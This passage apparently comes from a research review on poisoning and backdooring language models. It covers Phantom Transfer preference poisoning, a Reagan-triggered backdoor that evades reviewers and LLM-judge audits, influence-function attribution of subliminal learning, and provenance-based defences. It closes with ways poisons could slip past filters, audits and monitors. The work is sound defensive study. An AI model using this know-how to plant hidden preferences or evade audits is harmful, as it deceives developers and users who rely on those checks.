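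Filters face a harder task in this test than they would in most real attacks. Nearly all the main data sets contained only poisoned examples, so removing some left a smaller set that was still entirely poisoned. An outlier test that compares the examples only with one another also has no clean ones to use as a reference. The attack's success depends on the share of examples that are poisoned, not their number. In a separate test, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for their backdoors.

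The attack is hard to carry out through a web crawl. Even 1% of C4 is 3.65 million documents, and at the inclusion rate estimated by Graf and colleagues, an attacker would need about 2.8 billion attempts to place that many through comments. A company that supplies a whole fine-tuning set could carry it out much more easily. Draganov and colleagues didn't test the attack in pretraining, and didn't formally test whether human reviewers could spot a pattern in the answers.

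Auditing the finished models worked better, at least for the version without a trigger. The researchers asked the models direct questions, such as what they were loyal to, and used another language model to judge the replies. The judge flagged a problem in every evaluation of the poisoned models, but also in 30% of those of a clean model. It often failed to identify the problem. In audits of the four models that favoured Reagan, its explanations mentioned him at most 40% of the time, and never for two of the models. Petri, a program that questions a model over several rounds, scored the poisoned models about the same as the clean one.

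The researchers also built a backdoored version, in which a mention of Reagan made the model favour Catholicism. Half of its training examples were clean. The backdoor survived both the informed reviewer and rewording. Direct questions raised suspicion in 0% to 80% of evaluations, depending on the model, but the judge never identified the backdoor. Draganov and colleagues recommend also auditing a model's internal states, for example by comparing them before and after fine-tuning.

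### When there may be no small set to find

None of the 11 treatments was an influence method. An influence search could in principle work here, as it could for the harmless-looking texts in *Winter Soldier*, but only if the effect is concentrated in a limited number of documents. If thousands of harmless-looking examples each contribute a little, there may be no small set to find.

Suppose that the total effect is T, that n documents contribute equally, and that the noise in each score has a standard deviation of σ. Each document then scores T/n on average, and the average over the whole group stands out from zero by

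(T/n) / (σ/√n) = T / (σ√n)

standard errors. Spreading the same effect over 10,000 documents instead of 100 makes each score 100 times weaker and the group's signal ten times weaker. This is an inference about Phantom Transfer, and it adds to the masking that redundant documents cause.

*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested influence methods on a related effect. The researchers fine-tuned models of 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters on lists of numbers written by a model with a preference for a particular animal. The fine-tuned models named that animal as their favourite more often. The researchers ranked the training data with EK-FAC and two simpler gradient comparisons. Their queries were answers that named the animal.

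The results varied widely by animal and model. Training the 3-billion-parameter model on the 30% of examples with the highest EK-FAC scores produced the full preference for dogs, while training it on only the lowest-ranked examples produced almost none. The same method separated the examples less well for elephants, and on the 7-billion-parameter model, rankings of whole examples were close to useless for every animal except dogs. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for these differences.

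Scoring individual tokens worked better than averaging scores over each example. When the preference was for dogs, training on the top-scoring 10% of tokens had as much effect as training on all of them. The researchers suggest that the preference comes from a small number of tokens scattered over many examples, so averaging hides part of the signal. A different method, which finds the tokens where models with other favourite animals would have written something else, usually gave the strongest signal. However, a developer who doesn't know the attacker's aim couldn't build those comparison models.

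So the effect can be concentrated, but more in tokens than in documents. The test also used an entirely poisoned data set and measured which parts of it mattered most. Separating poisoned examples from clean text remains untested, including for Phantom Transfer.

Poisoned texts can look harmless even when their effect comes from a small part of the corpus. The planted texts in *Winter Soldier*, for example, were a tiny share of the corpus, so a defender would have a limited set to find. Researchers have also used influence estimates to craft poisons, though with weak results on language models.

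If the effect is spread across many documents, knowing where the data came from may be more useful than ranking the documents. If one supplier provided all the poisoned examples, a developer can train a model without that supplier's data and see whether the preference disappears. Partition voting wouldn't help, because every part would contain about the same share of poisoned examples as the full dataset.

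### Combining these defences with an influence search

Provenance can narrow the search. Suppose the developer suspects that the poison is in comments, and 3.4% of the pages in C4 carry them. Scoring only those 12 million documents takes 3.4% of the compute of a full search and leaves fewer clean documents that could outrank the planted ones. In the earlier example of a list of 10,000, planted documents that averaged 3 standard deviations above the clean mean had a 15% chance of making the list. With 12 million candidates, the chance rises to about 44%. But if the attacker didn't use comments, the search will miss the planted documents. Embeddings can help group the remaining documents, so reviewers read one page from each group.

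Monitors and scanners can supply the query. When a monitor blocks a command, the developer has the bad output and the prompt that led to it, and CodeScan can recover the attacker's code without a trigger. An audit that reports only that something is wrong is less useful, because the developer still has to find out what the model favours before tracing it.

Some poisons would get past these defences. Poison Fountain's errors are separate, so they may leave no common behaviour to use as an influence query. If a backdoor were planted in fluent documents across hundreds of sites, with a trigger that nobody has typed, the documents would pass the filters and an auditor would have no behaviour to report. Training several models on separate parts of the corpus might still prevent the backdoor, but only if it depends on the number of planted documents and not on their share of the training data.
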